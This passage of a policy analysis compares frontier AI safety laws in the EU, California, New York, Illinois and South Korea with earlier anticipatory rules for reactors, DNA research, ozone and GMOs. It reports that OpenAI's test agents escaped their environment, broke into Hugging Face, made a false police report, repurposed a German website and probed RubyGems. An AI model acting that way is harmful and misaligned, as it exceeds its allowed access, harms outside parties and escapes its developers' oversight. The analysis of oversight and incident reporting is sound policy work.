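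The four nonprofit groups' suit, filed the week before California's, accuses Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of violating the same Unfair Competition Law. Among other evidence, Irreplaceable Education Fund quotes Anthropic's filing for investors, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The groups' case is much broader than Bonta's and may be harder to prove, since it depends on the general claim that the companies cannot control their models.

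Bonta's nuisance claim also has a weak point, because OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company, Hugging Face, did not interfere with a right of the public. Bonta answers that any service connected to the internet could be attacked next. If a judge accepts this, California will have a power to restrain dangerous testing that its legislature did not put in SB 53. If not, the state will have to rely mainly on its unfair competition claim.

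### What the EU did

The EU's rules worked better in one respect, since OpenAI notified the AI Office under the AI Act about the Hugging Face attack. It did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, in May, they targeted RubyGems, an online software registry.

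Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems incident in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered software flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm the allegation, and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

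This does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents", and it is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be. Under the EU's code, which OpenAI signed, a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face meets that description. Agents misusing a website as a noticeboard might not, and an unsuccessful attempt to exploit a flaw falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI seems to have interpreted the duty to report narrowly. This is an odd result for an early-warning system, because a report of the RubyGems incident, which happened about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, would have been more useful.

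According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, wrote that the office had been "very cooperative" until then, and that the request was less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

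Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over the break-ins.

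The Commission may not have the power to punish what happened. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development activity that takes place before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models in an internal test, so on a literal reading, OpenAI's duties for those models had not begun.

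There are also good arguments that the Act applies before a model's release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. Providers must also notify the Commission when they learn that a model will reach the compute threshold, which may happen during training. The exclusion in Article 2 does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The agents were acting in the real world when they reached the internet and broke into a company, although OpenAI could reply that it had planned a laboratory test.

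The courts might reconcile these provisions by holding that the duties apply only once a company puts a model on the market, but that the company must then show that it managed the risks of developing it. This reading would respect the exemption and still give Article 55 some meaning. However, the Act would not cover a model that was never put on the market, unless the company used it internally for something essential to its services.

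The Commission can work around the problem for now by asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they secure and monitor the models they sell, which the Act undoubtedly covers. A company that can't contain an experimental model may well have the same weaknesses elsewhere. But if the exemption does protect testing, the EU's duties on developers would be weakest at the stage when, according to California, they remove the safeguards.

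In early December, the requests were still the main public result of the investigation, and lawyers such as Mätzler were advising other providers on what to learn from them. If the answers do not satisfy the AI Office, it can test the companies' models itself.

### How the rules began to change

OpenAI published its own proposal on 21 August, a month after announcing the attack. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI had opposed both SB 53 and SB 1047.

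The proposal would fix the most obvious gap, but OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly. A model's conduct would count if it could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify. The false report to the Philadelphia police would not, and the takeover of the German website might not unless it exposed something confidential. An agent that seized control of OpenAI's own computers would also fall outside the definition, because OpenAI is not a third party. The company did propose stronger protections against models that get around its internal security, but these would not require it to report such incidents. A broader definition might cover any case in which a model acted outside its developer's control in a way that could cause serious harm.

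Legislators introduced the bills behind California's two new laws on AI auditors in early 2025, more than a year before the attack. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, which covers organisations that assess AI models, and Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, which covers the register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. The incidents led Newsom to issue an executive order in September that told state agencies to fast-track both laws. The order also convened four outside experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and asked them to consider how the state and companies could shut down a dangerous model.

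The state published the resulting recommendations on 18 November, two days after Bonta filed his suit. The governor's announcement shows that they go well beyond the existing law, and in some places beyond the bill Newsom had vetoed.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Recommendations of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable care, judged by a court | The developer's own framework | Baseline standards set by the state |
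| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Not required | Independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Covered some events without injury or damage | Mostly after death or injury | Broader reporting |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to do it | Not required | Verified shutdown plans, and a state power to order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Self-improving AI | No specific rule | No specific rule | A state power to limit it |

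The last row concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. People might then lose track of how the newer models work and whether they are safe. No earlier California bill on frontier models had proposed capping this. A cap would also be the hardest recommendation to carry out, because AI already helps write the software that companies use to build new models. Legislators would have to decide how much human involvement is enough, and inspectors would need access inside the companies to check it.

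The recommendations on testing and reporting respond more directly to what happened in July. Independent testers who examined a model during training might have discovered that its test environment was insecure. Broader reporting could have alerted officials to the incidents in May. A shutdown order would not have helped Hugging Face unless someone had first noticed the attack, so the power to issue one depends heavily on better monitoring and faster reports.

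In 2026, Newsom accepted much of what he had rejected in 2024, including mandatory outside checks and the means to shut down a model. When Mission Local asked in September whether the veto had been a mistake, a spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law provides for yearly recommendations, but only the legislature can act on them.

The November proposals are not yet a bill, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign one. The companies may resist state standards more strongly than the reporting rules that OpenAI has endorsed. Congress could also block state standards before California adopts them. For now, a developer whose agents break into another company must report the attack to California only if it meets narrow conditions, which the Hugging Face case did not meet.

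## What made these laws possible before a catastrophe

By the time OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, the EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois had already adopted their frontier AI laws. Each of the seven enablers played some part in at least one of these places. But most of them were also present when SB 1047 was vetoed, when President Trump revoked Biden's order and when Britain did not introduce its bill, so they can't fully explain why the laws passed.

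### Expert warnings and public attention

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk signed it. In May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

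In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act replied to the first letter. They found parts of it alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules for very powerful AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) cites the May statement as evidence that experts took loss of control seriously.

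Warnings alone didn't get a law passed. Rishi Sunak took them seriously enough to host a summit, but Britain still has no frontier AI law. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported SB 1047, but other prominent scientists, including Fei-Fei Li, opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill, then chose Li to help lead his working group. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that the group mostly recommended what Newsom had vetoed, though it didn't seriously discuss legal liability. Agreement among experts who had been on opposite sides may have helped SB 53 more than another warning would have.

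Public concern rose quickly after the release of ChatGPT. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It then hardly changed, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. Concern was about as high when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 as when he signed SB 53.

Polls on the laws themselves had similar results. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that 84% of New Yorkers backed the RAISE Act, but Hochul still had it rewritten. In California, the San Francisco Public Press reported that 70% of people supported strong AI laws in a survey by TechEquity, which campaigns for such laws. Most voters were probably not thinking about biological weapons. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told Transformer that compulsory disclosures about biological risk would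 not make the average American trust AI companies more. Public attention gave politicians a reason to act on AI, but they could still choose what to do.

### Legal templates and regret over social media

Using earlier rules as templates made the later laws much easier to write. The American states took their compute threshold from Biden's executive order, and New York took most of its final text from California. About 95% of the industry-friendly provisions that New York imported match California's wording, according to the San Francisco Public Press (2026), and New York narrowed the definition of a reportable incident by copying just 12 lines.

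A template can also weaken a law. New York's legislators had written a stricter bill, but Hochul had a ready-made alternative in SB 53. Available templates did not lead Britain to pass a law, though it could have borrowed from the EU or California at any time after 2025.

Many American legislators regretted how they had handled social media. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Senator Richard Blumenthal said at a hearing in May 2023, and he urged his colleagues not to repeat the mistake with AI. Congress has passed no frontier AI law since then. Wiener made a similar argument for SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

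Regret may still have influenced who wrote the bills. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, had already persuaded the New York legislature to pass a law on children's use of social media. He told Transformer that he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies tried to stop that bill. His experience gave him a reason to act early and some confidence that he could win. The EU had less to regret, since it had adopted broad rules for online platforms in 2022.

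### Cheap precautions and a small number of firms

SB 53 codified the leading companies' voluntary commitments, as Senator Scott Wiener said in July 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the transparency SB 53 required "is something that Anthropic actually already does" (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

A company may want its existing practice to become law. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic argued that without SB 53, laboratories could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Alex Bores, the other sponsor of the RAISE Act, was more critical of the industry. He told Transformer that companies had not kept their 2023 pledges to the White House and were releasing models without public safety reports. By his account,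 companies were skipping precautions that cost little.

Opposition to a bill seems to have depended more on what it demanded than on how many firms it regulated. When SB 53 passed, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI were large enough to be subject to all of its requirements, according to the San Francisco Public Press. SB 1047 would have covered a similarly small group, yet 165 companies and organisations registered their opposition to it. Many of them would never have trained a covered model, but investors and start-ups that build on other companies' models feared that legal liability would make developers release fewer of them. Just before the final votes on SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed nine organisations that opposed the bill or wanted further amendments. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions, but the difference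 is still large.

### What differed when rules failed

| Measure | Demands beyond existing practice | Position of companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for the largest models | Moderate: a binding duty to reduce risks, with large fines | Some European developers lobbied for self-regulation | In force |
| Biden's executive order | Small: reports to the government | Leading developers had made similar pledges | Revoked |
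| SB 1047 | Large: reasonable care, a ban on unreasonable risk, audits | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it | Vetoed |
| South Korea's Article 32 | Moderate on paper, with tiny fines | Most complaints concerned other parts of the Act | In force |
| SB 53 | Small | Anthropic for, OpenAI and Meta against | In force |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Large: a ban on unreasonable risk | Trade groups and investors opposed it | Replaced |
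| RAISE Act as amended | Small | Industry groups welcomed it | Takes effect in 2027 |
| Illinois law | Moderate: yearly audits from 2028 | OpenAI and Anthropic for | Takes effect in 2027 |
| British bill | Small: existing test agreements become binding | Companies already let officials test some models | Never published |

In California, the governor decided the outcome. The legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53 easily, the latter by 29 to 8 in the Senate and 57 to 7 in the Assembly, but the governor vetoed the first and signed the second. The executive also decided the outcome in New York, in Washington and in London, where ministers never gave Parliament a bill to vote on.

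A governor has more reason than most individual legislators to worry about losing a large industry. In 2024 Newsom said that California dominated AI and that he didn't want "to lose that competitiveness", according to *It's Round 2 in California*. SB 53 gave him much less to worry about. But in the year between the bills, he had also received a report from his own experts, the companies had published more alarming test results, and Congress had failed to block state laws. California's experience alone isn't enough to separate the effect of a weaker bill from the effect of these events.

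New York offers a cleaner comparison, and the best evidence that small demands helped these laws pass. The same governor considered two texts within a few months, with the same public, companies and evidence about AI. She insisted on replacing the text with large demands and accepted the one with small demands.

Low cost was not enough in Britain, though, where ministers had little leverage over foreign companies. California had no such problem because most of the developers were based there. The EU's developers are mostly foreign too, but its market is far larger than Britain's, so leaving it would cost them more. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

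Biden's order failed in a different way. Its low cost and the companies' cooperation helped get it adopted but did not stop the next president from revoking it.

The EU is the main exception to the pattern in the American states. It adopted duties with real penalties over the objections of its own developers and three of its largest governments. One reason may be that no single politician could veto the Act. In the Council, even France, Germany and Italy together needed at least one more government to block it. They also got part of what they wanted through the code of practice.

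### What the lobbyists opposed, won and spent

Nobody has published a record of who asked for each of the final cuts to SB 53. Wiener's spokesperson told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics took part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener talked with TechNet, a trade group. His office said it was "unable to answer" questions about individual edits, and the legislature later refused to release its correspondence.

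After the main cuts, the companies' allies still had objections. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association listed them in a joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduces. They called the quarterly summaries of internal risk unnecessary, objected to explaining redactions and to special whistleblower rules for one industry, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any fine. The final Act included none of these changes.

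The letter also criticized the bill's revenue test for leaving out small companies with dangerous models. This criticism contradicts the usual industry argument that AI rules crush start-ups. Covering these companies would have made the bill more complete but also given it many more opponents.

Spending figures show how much the industry cared but can't be matched to particular clauses, since they usually cover everything a company lobbied on. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) gives these figures for lobbying in California:

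| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Position on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 million | More than $3.5 million | None in public |
| Meta | Less than in 2025 | At least $4.6 million | Against |
| Anthropic | None reported | More than $200,000 | For |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | More than $155,000 | Against |

Google's 2024 lobbying total includes its lobbying against a bill to fund journalism. It was the larger budget, and the industry defeated the stricter AI bill that year. But Anthropic outspent OpenAI in 2025, so lobbying money was not all on one side.

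Much larger sums went into elections. In 2025 Meta put $20 million into a committee to support California candidates who favoured fewer AI regulations. Investors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started a national group called Leading the Future with an initial $100 million, according to Issue One (2025). These groups could frighten politicians without spending anything in a particular race.

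In New York, the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills, as Transformer found in public records. Leading the Future ran an advertisement attacking Bores the same week that Hochul proposed her rewrite. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes one person who had seen the rewrite as saying that the group had "scared her". Hochul's office replied that donations had no effect on government decisions. The advertisement probably came too late to prompt the rewrite, although the group's money was already well known. Supporters of regulation had money too, and a fundraiser that Bores co-hosted raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. The timing and content of her changes are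 consistent with industry pressure, but they don't prove that any particular payment caused them.

### Three explanations

**Companies accepted rules that codified what they already did.** If this is right, they should have tolerated disclosure rules and fought anything stricter, and they largely did. They fought hardest against SB 1047's liability provisions and New York's release ban, and neither is in the final laws. But OpenAI opposed SB 53 even though it already published a safety framework, so the direct cost of compliance can't have been its only concern.

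**Companies wanted to head off stricter or conflicting rules.** If this explanation is right, a company should resist the first state law, support later copies of it, and ask that compliance with one set of rules count everywhere. OpenAI's behaviour fits well. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. After SB 53 became law, OpenAI supported the Illinois bill, and its testimony cited the effort to create a national standard, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz also warned of "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes", as quoted in Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

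The Illinois audit is harder to explain this way, because no other state required one. OpenAI may have expected audits to come anyway and preferred to help design them. Legislators also limited the burden on companies. They delayed the audit and clarified what qualifications the auditor needs and how company secrets are protected, partly in response to Anthropic, according to Capitol News Illinois. They also made clear that the law gives private citizens no right to sue.

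**One possible explanation is that legislators acted on foresight.** If so, we would expect them to have proposed more than the companies wanted, aimed at harms that had not yet happened, and accepted some political risk. Wiener, Bores and Gounardes did all three. In September 2025 Wiener told a sceptical colleague that if the state did nothing and something went "badly awry", the reaction could crush innovation. He was arguing that an early, light rule protects against a later, harsher one. The explanation fits South Korea poorly, because its legislators were thinking mainly about industrial policy.

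Foresight best explains why the American bills existed, because no company asked for SB 1047 or the first RAISE Act. The companies' interests better explain which provisions survived. The wish for uniform rules became more important after SB 53 passed, when companies could no longer hope to avoid state law entirely.

### Whether harm came first

One could object that the timing of these laws needs no explanation, because AI had already done serious harm. Criminals were using deepfakes for fraud and sexual abuse before any of these laws passed. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53, another family sued OpenAI over their son's suicide.

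These were different harms, and legislators treated them separately. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection distinguished risks that had "already had real-world impacts", such as deepfakes, from the less established risks of mass harm and loss of control. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* describes two other California bills, SB 243 and AB 1064, which dealt with companion chatbots. SB 53 would not have required a company to report either suicide.

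The dates also support this reply, at least for the earliest measures. EU negotiators agreed their rules in December 2023, and Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before either lawsuit. By the time of SB 53, the deaths had made AI companies less popular and may have made any AI bill easier to sign. The objection is strongest for South Korea, where anger over deepfakes helped pass a law that also included duties covering the largest models.

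### What so few cases can show

Five places adopted these laws, but New York and Illinois copied California, so counting the three states as separate cases would overstate the evidence.

The cases are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. The EU's law shows that legislators don't always need the industry's consent, and the lack of a bill in Britain shows that cheap duties, available templates and a small number of firms are not always enough to produce a law. The cases can't show how much the warnings of 2023 or the arrival of ChatGPT mattered, because every government was exposed to both at the same time. The comparison also leaves out governments that never considered a frontier AI law, some of which may have had most of the same favorable conditions.

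More cases of this kind are unlikely, because any legislature that acts now already knows that AI agents have attacked outside organisations.

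## How the laws compare with earlier safety rules made before disaster

Between 1954 and 1990, governments adopted anticipatory safety rules for nuclear reactors, genetic engineering in laboratories, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the release of genetically modified organisms. All four sets of rules limited what people could do, whereas most of the frontier AI laws mainly require companies to describe what they do.

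### Four earlier rules

The US Congress opened nuclear power to private companies with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Scientists had known for decades that radiation could cause cancer, and an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, but no civilian reactor had yet caused a disaster. A company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to load the fuel. According to Walker's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (2000), the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) checked each application first, followed by a committee of outside experts and then the AEC's commissioners. The Act remains the fundamental US law on nuclear energy and still requires licences, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Governing Legislation*.

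In 1973, biologists worried that someone using recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into one that spread disease. This danger was pure conjecture. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson 1982), describes what followed. An expert panel asked researchers to postpone certain experiments, and about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency that funds medical research, turned these into guidelines. The guidelines required laboratories to match their containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and prohibited some experiments. Local review boards and the NIH checked researchers' plans. The NIH relaxed the guidelines many times but never abolished them.

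The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In 1974 two chemists had theorised that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that blocks cancer-causing ultraviolet radiation. Twenty-four countries promised to halve production and use by 1999, as Time's *A Breath of Fresh Air* reported. Governments counted their own production, and independent expert panels reviewed the science. Proof that CFCs were destroying ozone came in March 1988, six months after the signing. Countries then tightened the treaty, and the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90, according to Benedick's *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005).

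It is debatable whether the Montreal Protocol came before harm. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, calls it preventive action against "speculative future dangers", though he has an obvious interest in presenting it as farsighted. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) notes that British scientists had reported a huge hole in the ozone layer in May 1985 and blamed CFCs. According to Benedick, most scientists then saw the hole, which appeared every spring over Antarctica, as an anomaly that might have natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had found no meaningful loss of ozone over the latitudes where most people live. The treaty therefore came after visible damage to the ozone layer, but before proof of the cause or any measured harm to people.

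The European Community regulated genetically modified organisms without citing any past accident. *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) relied on the principle of preventive action, because modified organisms might reproduce, cross borders and have irreversible effects. Anyone who wanted to release one, even in a field trial, had to send a national authority a technical dossier and a risk assessment, then wait for written consent. The authority had 90 days to reply and could run its own tests and inspections. Selling a product required a further consent, to which other member states could object. In 2002 the EU replaced the directive with *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), which still required developers to notify the authorities before a release.

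### Scores on the six tests

The table applies the six tests of a strong rule to the earlier rules and the AI laws in their current form. China is not included because it has no frontier AI law, although it requires companies to get permission before opening a chatbot to the public.

| Rule | Binds | Safety standard or permission | Covers development and internal use | Outsiders verify | Penalties matter | Survives pressure |
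|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor licensing, 1954 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US DNA guidelines, 1976 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| EU directive on modified organisms, 1990 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | So far |
| California | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | So far |
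| New York | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Illinois | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Too early |
| South Korea | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |

Several of these scores are open to dispute.

**Reactor licensing.** The AEC was independent of the companies, but it had a stake in the industry's success because Congress had also told it to promote nuclear power. In 1956 a group of utilities wanted to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The outside experts concluded that there was "insufficient information" to be sure it would be safe, but the AEC issued a conditional construction permit by three votes to one. Its chairman had already told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The score for verification is still "yes" because outsiders examined the design before anyone built it, and because Congress fixed part of the problem in 1957 by making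 the experts' reports public and requiring hearings. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but nobody was hurt.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1976) applied its DNA guidelines to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily. The main sanction was the loss of federal money, which could end a professor's research but meant little to a company with private funding. Local boards also belonged to the institutions they supervised. The guidelines get a "yes" for survival because the NIH relaxed them as evidence came in but rejected a proposal to make them voluntary.

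The Montreal Protocol binds governments, which must then control their own companies. It relied on figures that governments reported themselves and set no fines, but it restricted trade with countries that did not join.

The European Community's directive on genetically modified organisms covered field trials but not work in sealed laboratories, which a companion directive regulated. It left fines to national law, but a company without consent could not lawfully sell its product.

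The EU's AI law goes beyond disclosure by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or require providers to get permission. The law only partly covers development, because lawyers dispute whether its research exemption applies to internal tests. Companies choose their own evaluators, but the AI Office can also test a model itself.

California's law gets a "yes" for binding companies because it fines those that break their own frameworks, though companies can rewrite them. California, Illinois and New York all cover internal use through confidential summaries, but don't limit what a company may do. Illinois gets "partly" for verification because its auditors check whether a company follows its procedures but don't have to test the model. New York gets a "no" for survival because its legislature replaced the original RAISE Act three months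 after the governor signed it. One could instead score only the amended text, which has not yet taken effect.

South Korea requires developers to manage and reduce risks, so it gets the same "partly" rating as the EU. The law has survived only in part because the government has suspended fines for at least a year.

The last column favors the earlier rules because they have existed long enough to be tested. A "so far" for an AI law could become a "yes" or a "no" within a few years. The other columns depend less on age, and in those the AI laws and the earlier rules differ most in whether they set a standard or require permission.

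### Where the EU and the American states differ

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that European and American rules differ in what they cover but govern models in largely the same way. Under both, a developer writes a safety framework, assesses and reduces the risks, and publishes at least part of the framework.

The EU law covers more models than the American state laws, because its threshold is a tenth of theirs and the Commission can designate smaller models. It also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Under the EU law, a developer may have to report an incident that harms one person or damages the environment, while the state laws mostly require a report only if there is a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

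The most important difference is in what officials can do. The Commission can test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. SB 53 gives California officials no comparable powers, even when they receive an alarming report.

The states are stricter than the EU in a few respects. They require large developers to publish their frameworks, while the EU's code requires only a summary, and only where publication is necessary. New York and Illinois require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas the EU's code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Illinois will also require a yearly audit of every large developer, with no exception for one whose new model resembles an older, safer one.

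California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that was in some ways stricter than the European law. Experts told CSIS that even firm supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found it too burdensome. EU negotiators never considered some of its provisions, such as duties for the owners of computing clusters. The bill was vetoed, and the Californian law that replaced it is much weaker.

### What a violation would cost a large developer

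Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of $50 billion and breaks its duties under each law. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover:

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

The other laws cap penalties at fixed amounts, regardless of the company's size. California's cap is $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis. New York allows $3 million for repeat violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* allows the same amount for repeat violations. South Korea's maximum is about $20,300.

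| Law | Maximum fine | Share of turnover | Time in which the company takes in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million each | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| California | $1 million each | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| South Korea | $20,300 | 0.00004% | 13 seconds |

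California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to match the EU's maximum penalty. New York or Illinois would have to prove 501, because their cap is higher for each violation after the first.

These figures matter most when following the rules is expensive. The company takes in about $137 million a day. If its safety framework called for one more day of testing, and the delay cost 1% of a day's revenue, the company would lose about $1.4 million, so skipping the test and paying California's maximum fine would be cheaper.

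A fine smaller than the cost of obeying can't deter a company on its own. The company might still obey, because breaking the law would damage its reputation and give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit under other statutes. In the EU, $1.5 billion is only the maximum fine, and the Commission has not yet fined anyone for breaching these duties.

The earlier rules mostly didn't depend on fines. A utility that failed to get an operating licence had an expensive building it could not use, and in 1990 a seed company could not sell in Europe without written consent. Such a loss grows with the investment, so legislators do not have to guess the right fine decades in advance. Among the frontier AI laws, only the EU's gives officials a similar power, by letting them restrict or recall a model.

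### Whether disclosure is a weak precedent or a sound first step

The first reason to consider the AI laws weak precedents is that they mostly require disclosure, let companies write their own standards, and don't require permission to release a model. If a utility in 1956 had needed only to publish its own safety plan, the dispute over the reactor near Detroit would have begun after construction, if at all.

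Company standards are also uneven. CSIS calls the measures that most governments have adopted the minimum common denominator. It cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. A tracker by the Midas Project gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse for keeping the safety promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024. A law that makes such companies follow their own frameworks may only turn a low standard into a legal requirement.

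Politics shaped the focus on transparency as much as evidence did. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed this focus partly to the controversy over SB 1047. New York and Illinois largely copied the approach, and other legislatures may now do so as if it were the natural way to regulate AI.

Defenders of disclosure argue that governments do not yet know enough to write good standards, and that laws like SB 53 will supply the evidence. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make this case and expect governments elsewhere to face many of the same questions. AEI values SB 53 for holding developers to their safety commitments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law's catastrophic risk standard as a duty of care that courts can evaluate. This overstates the law, which lets a court consider whether a company followed its framework or misled the public, but not whether it was careful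 enough.

The ozone treaties are the best historical evidence for starting with disclosure, because a weak first agreement did not stop governments from making a strong one. The 1985 Vienna Convention provided for research, cooperation and monitoring but no controls, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* reports that many people were disappointed. But the Montreal Protocol introduced controls in 1987, and governments soon made them much stricter.

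The evidence behind the Montreal Protocol on ozone came from people who did not work for the chemical companies. About 150 scientists from various countries spent more than a year on a joint assessment before the negotiations, and the Protocol later gave independent panels a permanent role. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, developers produce most of the evidence, and much of it is confidential. California's officials may receive hundreds of pages on catastrophic risk and be unable to test any of the claims in them.

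Reporting rules can also exclude the most useful evidence. American and Japanese satellites passed over the ozone hole for years without raising an alarm, because engineers had programmed their computers to reject readings far below what existing models predicted. SB 53 has a similar flaw, since it didn't require a report even on the Hugging Face break-in.

Disclosure is therefore a reasonable place to start, but only if the state collects the right facts and someone independent checks them. The EU comes closest to meeting these conditions. Illinois will partly meet the condition on independent checks from 2028. California would do much better if its legislature adopted the November 2026 recommendations on testing and incident reports.

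### Whether early rules fix the wrong thing

A legislature that acts early may regulate something that later turns out not to matter. The compute threshold is the part of the AI laws most open to this objection, because legislators chose it when the best way to make a model more capable was to train it with more compute.

The threshold has aged badly as a measure of capability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on mathematics and programming as OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek built it on a model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

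6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

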